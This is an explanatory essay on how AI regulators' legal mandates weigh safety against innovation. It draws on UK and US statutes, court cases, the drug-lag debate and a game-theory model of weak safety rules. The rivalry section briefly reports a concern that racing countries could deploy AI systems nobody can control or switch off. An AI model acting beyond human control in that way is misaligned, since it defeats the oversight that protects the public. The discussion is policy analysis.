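# How AI regulators' mandates weigh safety against innovation

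## What a regulator's mandate is and how it can rank safety and innovation

A regulator is a public body that oversees an industry or activity, such as banking, air travel, medicines or, in a growing number of countries, artificial intelligence (AI). The law behind a regulator gives it a mandate, meaning its aims, duties and powers. Mandates that touch on AI often include two aims, safety (roughly, protecting people from harm) and innovation (roughly, developing and selling new things). Much of the time these aims don't conflict. When they do, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the wording of the mandate can settle part of that decision years in advance.

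Regulators have different powers. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, many of them license companies, control prices and settle disputes. Many also enforce standards for industry, but only a minority write such standards on their own. AI complicates this further because the body in charge may not be an AI regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy, describes how ministers told existing regulators to deal with AI wherever people use it, with a light touch, and held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models. How Britain weighs safety against innovation in AI therefore depends on mandates that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes.

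A regulator's mandate comes from the legislature. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues in *Parliament and regulators* (2024) that other bodies can do much of the routine scrutiny of regulators, but only parliament can set their statutory objectives and powers. In the United States, Congress sets them, and the Constitution requires it to give an agency at least an "intelligible principle" to follow, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001).

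Legislatures can also pass some of this work to ministers. Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed an extreme version in November 2023, in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. Under his bill, a minister would create an AI Authority by regulations and could later rewrite its functions and guiding principles, or dissolve it, if both Houses approved. The bill returned to the Lords in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 (HL Bill 76)* (2025), and remains a proposal.

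### Objectives, duties and powers

An objective is an aim the regulator exists to pursue, such as protecting the public from dangerous AI systems. A duty is something it must do, such as consulting companies before it makes a rule. A power is something it may do, such as ordering a company to hand over a model for testing.

A regulator that has an objective but no power to enforce it can only ask companies to cooperate. The United States has something close to this for advanced AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), and officials then had to design a scheme for examining powerful models before release. The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that companies take part voluntarily and that the order expressly rules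 out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

A regulator's legal duties can differ in strength. The section of UK financial services law titled *Secondary objectives and duty to have regard to regulatory principles* sets two duties for the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers. The PRA must act, "so far as reasonably possible", in a way that advances competition, competitiveness and growth. It must also "have regard to" a list of regulatory principles, which means only that it must consider them.

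In a 2020 case between the housing provider Inclusion Housing and the Regulator of Social Housing, a High Court judge explained why the wording of a regulator's duty matters. Under an "obligation of result", the court decides for itself whether the regulator achieved the result Parliament required, whereas under a "have regard" duty it asks only whether the regulator considered the matter rationally. However, he added that courts should often give considerable weight to an expert regulator's own view, so the two approaches would rarely lead to different answers in a case like the one before him.

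Too many duties can cause a regulator as much difficulty as weak ones. A House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that some of Britain's 90 regulators had many duties and objectives with no clear priority among them, Reuters reported. A regulator in that position has to rank them itself.

### What "safety" and "innovation" cover

"Safety" has meant different things in AI policy. Ritchie and colleagues recount that British legislators in the late 2010s worried mainly about biased and unfair systems, while a separate group of researchers worried about catastrophe from much more capable future ones. The US order of 2026 focuses on models' hacking ability. A regulator told only to make AI "safe" could spend its whole budget on any one of these concerns and claim to be fulfilling its mandate.

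"Innovation" is worse, because lawmakers and ministers use it more or less interchangeably with growth, competitiveness and low business costs. These can point in different directions. Take a rule that forces companies to pay for outside testing of their AI models:

- **Business cost** is the money companies spend because of the rule. It is the easiest of the four to count.
- **Innovation** is the flow of new products. Testing may delay it, but strict rules can also speed it up. Justice Stephen Breyer made this point in *Whitman* about car exhausts: a senator had warned that the 1970 emissions limits could destroy the car industry, and the industry got the catalytic converter instead.
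- **Competitiveness** is a country's position against its rivals. If the rule covers every model on sale in the country, foreign companies pay too, and domestic ones may lose no ground at all.
- **Growth** is the increase in what the whole economy produces. Money that an AI company pays to a testing company is still income for somebody. On the other hand, if thousands of businesses have to wait for a useful model, the loss could be far bigger than the testing bill.

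Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing in December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he worried that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. This concern is separate from whether inventors leave, since a country could lose access to foreign technology while keeping all its own inventors.

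Drafters rarely keep innovation, growth, competitiveness and low regulatory burdens separate. Lord Holmes's bill combines proportionality, the cost of implementation and "UK international competitiveness" in one principle on burdens, while support for innovation appears elsewhere as something for the AI Authority to monitor. The UK government's guidance on economic growth lists innovation as one of seven "drivers" of growth, as the law firm Bates Wells notes, so it treats innovation as a means to growth.

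### One testing rule under five rankings

Suppose the testing rule requires companies to give outside testers an AI model for 90 days before release, which costs companies £200 million a year in fees and delayed sales. A 30-day test would cost £70 million and prevent four-fifths as much harm. These figures are invented, but the US government has considered the same two periods. An early outline of the US order gave the government 90 days with each advanced model, and the final version asked companies for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary scheme in August.

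**Safety alone.** The best-known law of this type is the part of the US Clean Air Act at issue in *Whitman*. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting them. An AI regulator with this kind of mandate would ask how much risk from a new model is acceptable, and whether it takes 90 days of testing to get the risk that low. It would not consider the £200 million. If the last 60 days of testing catch dangers that matter, the regulator should choose 90.

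A mandate that bars a regulator from weighing cost when it sets a safety standard still leaves it some discretion. Breyer pointed out that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and that people accept risks from football equipment that they would never accept from drinking water. He also thought the EPA could count any harm to health that a rule itself causes. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning to shorten the test if delay were dangerous, for example because the new model would find and fix security holes that the old one misses. Cost can also be considered at a later stage. Under the Clean Air Act, states may consider it when they choose how to meet the limits, and the EPA may consider it, up to a point, when it sets deadlines. The AI equivalent would be a 90-day rule that starts in three years instead of next year.

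**Safety plus a have-regard duty.** Safety remains the aim, but the regulator must also consider something else, without having to achieve it. The UK's Growth Duty, in the *Deregulation Act 2015*, is one example. Under it, the regulator must consider how the £200 million would affect growth and whether the rule is necessary and proportionate, but it can still choose 90 days. The UK government's guidance, *Growth duty*, leaves the balancing to regulators.

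Looking at costs changes a regulator's decision only if it reveals something new. For example, small developers might bear a large share of a rule's cost while their models pose hardly any of the risk. Exempting them would save a lot of money with almost no loss of safety, but a regulator that had never looked at costs might not have noticed.

A regulator can have a primary and a secondary objective, as the PRA does. It must actively pursue the secondary objective, but only as far as the primary one allows. If safety is primary and innovation secondary, the regulator must look for the version of a rule that helps innovation most without reducing safety. If 30 days of testing protected people exactly as well as 90, it would have to choose 30.

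A 30-day test protects them only four-fifths as well as the longer one. The mandate could be read as putting safety first, so that the regulator can't trade away the missing fifth. But a 30-day test still advances safety compared with no test, and somebody could argue that the primary objective requires no more than that, which would allow the shorter test. Parliament's phrase for the PRA, "in a way that advances its objectives", fits either reading. An objective to *secure* safety would be much less ambiguous than one to *advance* it.

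**Two equal objectives.** The nearest example is American dam licensing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) originally focused mainly on power production, but since 1986 it has had to give "equal consideration" to energy conservation and to fish and wildlife, as Kay and Cohen explain. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. In a court brief, FERC (2020) argued that the law requires it to consider every aspect of the public interest, but not to set particular goals for any one resource.

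An AI regulator with two equal objectives would look for the test that gives the best overall mix of safety and innovation. It could defend a 90-day test, a 30-day test or possibly no test at all, and it could openly accept more danger in exchange for faster releases. Since the law doesn't say how much safety to give up for a given gain in innovation, a new chair could reverse the decision without any new evidence. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on agencies with several missions and finds that mixed goals can blur an agency's purpose and reduce its employees' effort, but that combining missions can also help it share information. It also finds that performance depends on things statutes don't mention, such as the professional backgrounds of the staff and how close together the divisions sit.

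**A cost-benefit test.** The regulator adds up the rule's expected gains and losses in money and compares the totals. Suppose the 90-day test prevents £300 million of harm a year and costs £200 million. It passes with a surplus of £100 million. But the 30-day test prevents £240 million of harm for £70 million, a surplus of £170 million, so a regulator that wants the largest surplus will choose 30 days. The extra 60 days cost £130 million and prevent only £60 million of harm. The 90-day test has the larger surplus only if it prevents more than £650 million of harm a year, because the final fifth of that harm is then worth more than the extra £130 million. Nobody can estimate the harm from unreleased AI models that precisely, so people who disagree about the rule end up arguing over the estimate.

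Courts can require a regulator to consider cost even when the law doesn't mention it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court considered a different section of the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding, because it isn't rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars of benefit. This requirement is looser than a full cost-benefit test, but it contrasts with another section of the same Act that forbids the EPA to consider cost.

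Many mandates mix these types. Lord Holmes's bill would require the AI Authority only to "have regard to" the principle that regulation should deliver safety. The Authority would owe the same regard to proportionate burdens and competitiveness, so the list doesn't put safety first, despite the safety language.

### Changing the decision or changing the reasons

The weight a mandate gives to innovation matters only if the regulator would have decided differently without the innovation duty. If it would have ordered 90 days of testing either way, the duty has only added a few paragraphs to the published reasons.

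In 2019 the Regulator of Social Housing publicly graded Inclusion Housing as failing its standards on governance and financial viability, without mentioning economic growth. When the case went to court, the regulator's witness said that the Growth Duty didn't apply to it. The judge thought that on a natural reading it did, but found that this made no difference because it was "practically certain" that the regulator would have reached the same result anyway. Bates Wells concludes that a regulator which considers the duty, and records that it did so, is unlikely to lose in court unless it acts in a wholly disproportionate way. This single case, in which the regulator had serious worries about a landlord's finances, is decent evidence of how courts treat the duty but weak evidence of what happens inside regulators, where staff may drop a costly idea long before anyone could sue over it.

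Cost can also change a decision without appearing in the stated reasons. For example, a regulator with a safety-only mandate that wants to avoid a dispute over £200 million could settle on 30 days and justify the number entirely with test results. *Whitman* leaves room for this because the Court held that Congress doesn't have to specify how much of a harm is too much. The agency therefore has to choose the limit itself, but its official explanation can only mention health.

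Published reasons are therefore poor evidence of what a weighting does, and comparing drafts is more useful. The window in the US order was cut from 90 days to 30 between versions, and in the order's purpose clause Trump credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Washington Technology judged the shorter window, along with the ban on licensing, to be more favourable to industry. The two versions can't prove which argument led to the cut, but it came before any agency had a rule to write, so no regulator's mandate could have caused it. Britain is at an earlier stage, and no regulator there will have a compulsory testing rule for advanced models to weigh as long as ministers share Reynolds's view.

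## The argument over giving safety regulators an innovation duty

One argument for giving a safety regulator an innovation duty is that regulators are blamed more for approving dangerous products than for keeping good ones off the market. Journalists can find the victims of a dangerous product, but the people who would have gained from a blocked one usually never hear of it. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore refuse too many products, and the duty is meant to counteract this.

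In HM Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, reported that British regulators say they expect blame for the harms of innovation and little credit for its benefits. David Willetts, who chairs the Regulatory Innovation Office, adds in *Regulation and innovation* (2026) that regulators are also badly placed to see those benefits. The government set up the office in 2024 to get new technologies past regulatory obstacles. One of Willetts's main examples is drones, which could do some of the inspections that send people up scaffolding. Fifty British workers died in falls from height in 2023–24. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates drones, is responsible for collisions in the air, but a different regulator is responsible for falls. A drone rule that slightly reduces collisions could therefore increase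 deaths overall.

Both have a stake in the matter, since the regulators are explaining their own caution and Willetts's office exists to speed things up. He doesn't estimate how many falls drones would prevent, but the logic is sound and follows a standard argument. Anyone who approves products can err by approving a harmful one or by delaying or refusing a good one. Demanding more evidence makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

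### The drug lag

Economists worked out this argument in most detail for medicines. Until 1962 an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Thalidomide, a sedative, then deformed thousands of babies abroad. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), recounts that the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. Doctors still gave it to about 20,000 patients as an experimental drug, and American mothers who had taken it gave birth to ten deformed babies. Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over trials and removed its deadline.

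Economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared drug introductions before and after the 1962 change in US law. Companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To rule out other causes, Peltzman used data from 1948–62 to predict new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962 if the law had stayed the same. The model rests on only 15 yearly observations, but US introductions also fell relative to Britain's, from 1.13 times as many in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71.

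The missing drugs would be no loss if they were useless, so Peltzman looked for evidence that the law had screened out the bad ones. He compared hospitals' drug purchases with those of other buyers, checked which drugs two states listed for public payment, and reviewed the American Medical Association's evaluations. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. He estimated that the amendments' cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

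His evidence on quality is weaker than his evidence on numbers. He counted 16 drugs as ineffective, unproven or no better than something cheaper among the 80 from 1960–62 that the association had evaluated, and nine among 94 from 1964–70. The share roughly halved, as Congress wanted, but Peltzman thought the difference too uncertain to rely on. The article leaves out drug safety, which he took up in a longer study. According to Seidman, he found no large safety gain there and no extraordinary advance lost, but thought Americans would probably do better to accept a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs.

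At Senate hearings in 1973 the FDA replied that the number of truly important new drugs had held steady for 22 years, and that Americans lacked no significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. Seidman points out that the second claim is close to circular, because "proven" meant proven to the FDA. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Much of Peltzman's case concerned drugs that companies had never developed, and he declined to judge the others because he was not a pharmacologist. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, produced a list by comparing the American and British markets. It included practolol, a heart drug sold only in Britain that suited some asthma patients who couldn't take the American alternative. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general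 use in the mid-1970s, so one of the standard examples of the drug lag is also an example of a regulator allowing a harmful drug onto the market.

The best evidence for the blame argument comes from Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner of the time. Seidman quotes him as saying that the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. But some of the delay arose because a single suspicious official could block heart drugs, and the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Managers then cleared the bottleneck without the agency having an innovation duty, and in 1974 Wardell told senators that it had improved markedly.

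In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), the economist Casey Mulligan found that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, which is the most persuasive case for the two-error argument. But lighter regulation doesn't always increase innovation. Mulligan also found that easier entry for generic drugs discouraged it, although the benefits of lower prices outweighed the loss.

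The drug-lag evidence also doesn't show that regulators need an innovation duty. The lag harmed patients' health, which a regulator whose aim is health can already take into account. The FDA's statute tells it to protect public health and to promote it by acting promptly, which the USC Schaeffer Center (2025) calls a dual mission. That mission covers both approving harmful drugs and delaying useful ones, without mentioning innovation. Willetts's drone example is similar, since deaths from falls are a safety matter. An AI regulator would need an innovation duty only for benefits outside its safety aim, such as cheaper legal advice or faster software development.

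### Approving today's product for the sake of tomorrow's

Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024), in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, examine two cases where FDA officials considered innovation in a decision. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, after a trial with twelve patients and no control group. Janet Woodcock, who made the decision, noted that without approval the manufacturer would lack the money to keep studying the drug and others like it. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, objected that approval would encourage other companies to apply before they had done the work and discourage anyone from developing something better. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaques in the brain, against its advisers' view of the evidence. The FDA's announcement mentioned that the accelerated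 approval route could spur more research.

Sachs and colleagues argue that officials should not consider innovation when deciding whether a drug is safe and effective. They say that innovation makes no difference if the drug passes on its merits, and that if it passes only because of innovation, the FDA has approved a drug that isn't good enough. Taken alone, this argument assumes its conclusion, because someone who cares about future patients would count the benefit to them as one of the merits.

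Their other two arguments are stronger. One is that doctors and patients treat FDA approval as a certificate that a drug works, so approval is less useful to them if it also rewards good prospects. The other is that a lenient approval makes it hard to refuse the next drug with the same kind of evidence, because American law forbids agencies to treat similar cases differently without good reason. The FDA's commissioner said that Exondys 51 would set no general precedent, but in 2019 and 2021 the agency approved two more drugs from the same company on similar grounds.

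Buyers' reaction to Aduhelm largely fit the trust argument. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, strictly limited coverage, and some hospitals refused to administer the drug. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on how many trials a drug should need, reports that the manufacturer withdrew Aduhelm in 2024 and that another fast-approved drug, for a fatal nerve disease, left the market the same year after failing a larger trial.

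Precedents could do more damage in AI than in medicine because the next generation of models arrives within months rather than years. If a regulator clears a little-tested model because its developer is small and promising, every rival can ask for the same treatment.

### Who speaks for industry

Critics also ask why a safety regulator should argue industry's side when others already do. In Britain, the Treasury, the business department and Willetts's own office all press for growth. American drug companies already have support from the patent office and the National Institutes of Health, which are both explicitly tasked with promoting innovation. Sachs and colleagues suggest that Congress could move the FDA's innovation programmes to bodies like these.

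The deeper worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Officials who must show how they have helped innovation will ask companies for evidence, because companies know best what a rule delays. The people the rule protects have no comparable department to supply evidence. Willetts accepts that capture by established businesses is a real risk, but replies that new technologies disrupt markets. His reply works for drone start-ups but is less convincing for the most advanced AI models, because a handful of very large companies develop them.

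Innovation is also easy to measure badly. Daniel Aaron and Avery Emery, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), complain that drug companies typically measure it by the number of new drugs developed each year, however little those drugs help. Cancer drugs make up 60% of accelerated approvals, the FDA's less demanding route. The average new cancer drug extends life by two to three months, at a list price of $283,000, yet it counts as innovation by the companies' measure. An AI regulator that measured innovation by the number of models released would have the same problem.

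Safety rules can also help to sell a product. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to aviation. In 1959 an American or Canadian passenger faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the odds in the United States and Europe are now about 1 in 29 million. They credit increasingly strict regulation, but engines and navigation improved over the same years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rules. They also define innovation as responsible innovation, which a safety rule could hardly reduce.

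Aduhelm is better evidence for the link between trust and sales, because buyers rejected it. This kind of trust probably matters most where customers can't judge quality themselves, as when a hospital buys diagnostic software. It matters less for chatbots, which became popular without any regulator's approval.

### Rivalry between nations

Many governments now defend light AI rules on grounds of national security. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but disputes the assumptions behind running it without rules.

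Abiri disputes the assumption that extra speed gives a lasting lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He notes that much of the research concerns environmental rules. Willetts cites a review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found that environmental regulation can be good for growth and that product-market regulation is the most harmful kind because it keeps newcomers out. A compulsory test before an AI model's release might spur invention, as car-exhaust limits did, or keep out start-ups that can't afford to wait.

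The last assumption is that a lead in AI makes the country safer. Abiri argues that deregulation would make it less safe, because it would make disinformation and cyberattacks easier now and bioweapons easier later, and would eventually rush companies into deploying systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's strongest point is that the gap between rivals is shrinking. If rivals can match a capability within months, a country gains little by racing. But strict rules at home also won't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long, and a lead of a few months could still matter if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader might then pull away. Abiri's argument is stronger for harms that a country's own models cause at home, since a fraudster in Ohio doesn't need a Chinese model if American ones will help.

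Even if the rivalry argument is right, it doesn't follow that a safety regulator should apply it. Judging whether a month's delay weakens a country against its rivals takes intelligence and diplomatic expertise. A safety regulator has little of either, so it would have to guess if it had a duty to consider competitiveness.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A regulator that has to serve both safety and innovation may be tempted by a mild rule that hardly anybody will notice. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that such a rule can reduce safety. Their game has a regulator and two companies. The "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model, and the "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The simplest version goes like this:

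1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, β₀, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, β₁, or walks away.

Each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue r, and each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, so its profit is δrβ₁ − c₀β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the generalist and the specialist, respectively.

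Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the two companies split the revenue evenly. With no rules, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to ensure a level of 0.49. The generalist then spends nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the work because a tiny profit is better than none, and safety falls to 0.49. With these values, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, in the worst case by about a quarter.

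| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue, unless one company takes all of it, some safety floor on the specialist alone will backfire. A floor at or above the unregulated level of safety can't backfire. They found the same pattern when they ran 49,686 games in which the companies choose the product's performance as well as its safety.

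The last row of the table shows a case where rules help everybody. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but collects only half the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. Binding safety floors on both companies solve this problem. Safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

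Britain regulates AI's uses but not the development of the most advanced models, which looks uncomfortably like the second row. The model can't establish whether Britain has the problem, because its numbers were chosen for convenience. It shows that weak rules can backfire, but not how often they do.

It also leaves out most of what makes the dispute over innovation duties hard. Safety is a single number, which puts a biased hiring tool on the same scale as help with a bioweapon. It assumes customers pay for safety, and the good result in the third row depends on that. It has no foreign rivals and doesn't count harm to people who never bought the product. The regulator isn't a player in the game. It has no mandate, and nobody lobbies or blames it.

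### Precaution and the "innovation principle"

Each side has a principle to cite. One is the precautionary principle, which appears in the EU's treaties. In its best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Willetts calls the principle dangerously vague, and says the EU stretched it to require developers to prove in advance that a new technology is completely safe. The Rio wording lets governments act before the science is certain and leaves open how much they should do, but it doesn't require developers to prove complete safety.

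Under the innovation principle, policymakers should assess how any new rule they consider would affect innovation. The principle came from the European Risk Forum, a Brussels think tank funded by chemical and tobacco companies, among others. In 2013 the heads of a dozen large companies urged the EU's leaders to adopt it, and member governments endorsed it in 2016. McLean's 2023 review for HM Government proposed adding a similar "innovation test" to Britain's official guidance on making rules. Other reformers want to go further and cap the total cost of rules.

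The innovation principle's origin shows who expected to gain from it, but doesn't make it wrong. The innovation and precautionary principles are less opposed than their supporters suggest. The precautionary principle concerns what to do when evidence is missing. The innovation principle, as its promoters worded it, requires only one more assessment, which makes it a have-regard duty. The two conflict only if that assessment becomes a presumption against acting until harm is proven.

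### Harms that can't be undone, and benefits close at hand

Peltzman's willingness to accept another thalidomide made some sense because a regulator can stop the damage, however terrible, by withdrawing the drug. Some AI harms may not be possible to stop. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Abiri worries about a more extreme case, in which competing countries deploy a system that nobody can switch off.

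Eguiluz and colleagues add the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that when a technology is new, nobody can foresee which rules it needs, and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. Early rules will therefore be partly wrong, which is a good reason to make them easy to revise, but not to delay them if the harm would be permanent.

Delay can also do permanent harm. People die waiting for treatments, and Peltzman's main complaint was about drugs that were never developed. The important questions are how large the loss could get and whether anyone could stop it once it had begun. For many uses of AI, the answers are reassuring. Willetts describes software that turns a family doctor's consultation into a letter to a hospital. Confusion about whether it counts as a medical device has slowed its spread. A mistake in a letter affects one patient and a doctor can correct it,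 while the benefit is immediate. A duty to consider innovation suits this case well, but it would be dangerous if it led a regulator to hurry the release of a model that could help people make weapons.

The strength of the blame argument also depends on the product. No one campaigns for a drug that was never invented, but a company with a finished AI model and millions of waiting customers will complain loudly about a delay. Software that writes doctors' letters has fewer advocates, so regulators are more likely to be over-cautious about it.

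An innovation duty gives little protection to officials who fear blame. After a disaster, a regulator that says the law required it to consider innovation will not get much sympathy. Willetts proposes that ministers decide how much risk is acceptable and state it in a letter of instruction, so that officials have cover if something goes wrong. McLean also wanted ministers to state acceptable levels of risk in advance, without overriding duties on public safety. Unlike a statutory duty to have regard to innovation, either approach would move the blame to ministers, whom voters can remove.

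## The UK's growth and innovation duties

Willetts and McLean want ministers to state how much risk is acceptable. Parliament has mostly written growth and innovation into regulators' legal duties instead. The Growth Duty covers 61 regulators, including those responsible for workplace and online safety. The two main financial regulators have a stronger duty, a secondary objective on competitiveness and growth. Since August 2025 the data protection regulator has also had to consider innovation and competition. None of these duties mentions AI, but they apply to it because Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators.

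### The Growth Duty

The government first tried codes of practice. According to Bates Wells, the first principle of the Regulators' Code is that regulators should support the businesses they oversee "to comply and grow". An earlier code had disappointed ministers. The official notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015* cite a review that found regulators tended to regard economic growth as subsidiary to their statutory duties. This was to be expected, since a statute outranks a code. The government therefore created a statutory growth duty as well.

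Section 108(1) of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires a regulator to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". This is weak even for a have-regard duty, because the regulator only has to bear in mind that promoting growth would be desirable, which hardly anyone disputes. Section 108(2) is more practical, requiring the regulator to consider how much it matters for growth that it acts "only when it is needed" and that its action "is proportionate". For a compulsory AI test, that would mean asking whether another law already deals with the danger and whether a shorter test would work nearly as well.

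Both questions push regulators towards doing less. Section 108 doesn't require them to ask whether they are doing too little, though weak regulation can also hold back growth. For example, a hospital that can't tell good diagnostic software from bad may decide to buy none.

Sections 109 to 111 set the duty's scope. Ministers choose which regulatory functions it covers, after consulting the regulators concerned, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. A new AI regulator would therefore not be subject to the Growth Duty until a minister added it. The duty can't cover devolved matters in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. It also doesn't apply to the conduct of court cases, so a regulator must consider growth when it writes a rule or decides whether to refer a case to prosecutors, but not in the prosecution itself.

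Section 110 allows ministers to issue guidance, again with the approval of both Houses, and regulators must have regard to that too. A regulator can depart from the guidance if it concludes that a passage is irrelevant or that other considerations outweigh it, as long as it records its reasons.

The growth duty took effect in March 2017. On 21 May 2024 the government extended it to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water, and updated the guidance. Ofcom matters most for AI because it enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires internet platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofgem is also relevant because it regulates the electricity networks that data centres need to connect to. The extension doesn't cover the competition powers that the three regulators share with the Competition and Markets Authority.

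*Growth duty*, the guidance ministers issued in 2024, states that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance" with a regulator's other duties, and that regulators should not seek growth "at the expense of necessary protections". The guidance treats rule-breaking as serious because such conduct harms the public and lets careless companies undercut careful ones, which then have less reason to spend money on complying. A regulator therefore can't use an AI company's fast growth as a reason to excuse it for breaking a safety rule.

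The guidance is less helpful to a regulator writing a new rule, because the regulator must then judge which protections are "necessary", and growth is one of the things it considers in doing so. Ministers expected no conflict in many cases, since protection gives consumers the confidence to try new products. Where there is a conflict, they accepted that other duties "may take precedence", whereas a safety floor would always do so.

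Regulators should also consider growth across the whole British economy over the medium to long term, not just in their own sector. This could help the case for an AI safety rule, because testing a model might add to its developer's costs but make thousands of other businesses more willing to use it.

Another passage could work against some AI safety rules. It lists signs that a regulator supports innovation, the first of which is that the regulator focuses on how people apply a technology rather than on the technology itself. For AI, this supports the disputed view that rules should bind only the businesses that adapt general-purpose models for particular uses, and not the models' developers. Laufer and colleagues showed that rules which bind only the adapters can make the final product less safe. Regulators don't have to follow the list, but one that wanted to regulate model developers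 would have to explain why.

The Growth Duty can also give a regulator more freedom. English courts can overturn a decision if the regulator considered something the law did not allow it to consider, so a regulator with a narrow safety mandate has a reason not to mention innovation. Ministers noted in the guidance that the duty allows a regulator to choose a more innovative option that it would otherwise have discounted. This may be the duty's most useful effect, because a regulator that already wants to use it can do so without anyone else having to enforce it.

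### The financial regulators' secondary objective

Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority, which regulated most of the British financial industry, had a weaker version of this duty. It had to have regard to "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom". After the banking crisis of 2008 Parliament replaced it with the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and dropped the competitiveness duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 restored the duty in a stronger form.

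The FCA oversees how financial companies treat customers and behave in markets. Its main objectives are to protect consumers and the integrity of the financial system, and to promote competition in consumers' interests. The PRA's main objectives are to promote the safety and soundness of banks and insurers and to protect insurance policyholders. The 2023 Act gave both regulators the further aim of facilitating the international competitiveness of the UK economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and its growth "in the medium to long term".

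The wording keeps this aim subordinate in several ways. A regulator must pursue it only "so far as reasonably possible", and only while advancing its main objectives. The regulator must *facilitate* competitiveness and growth, which is a weaker duty than bringing them about. It must also do so "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", which makes it harder for Britain to attract banks by setting weaker rules than other countries have agreed.

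The secondary objective requires the FCA and the PRA to act, which the Growth Duty does not. If two drafts of a rule would protect people equally well, the regulator must choose the one that is better for growth, where it reasonably can.

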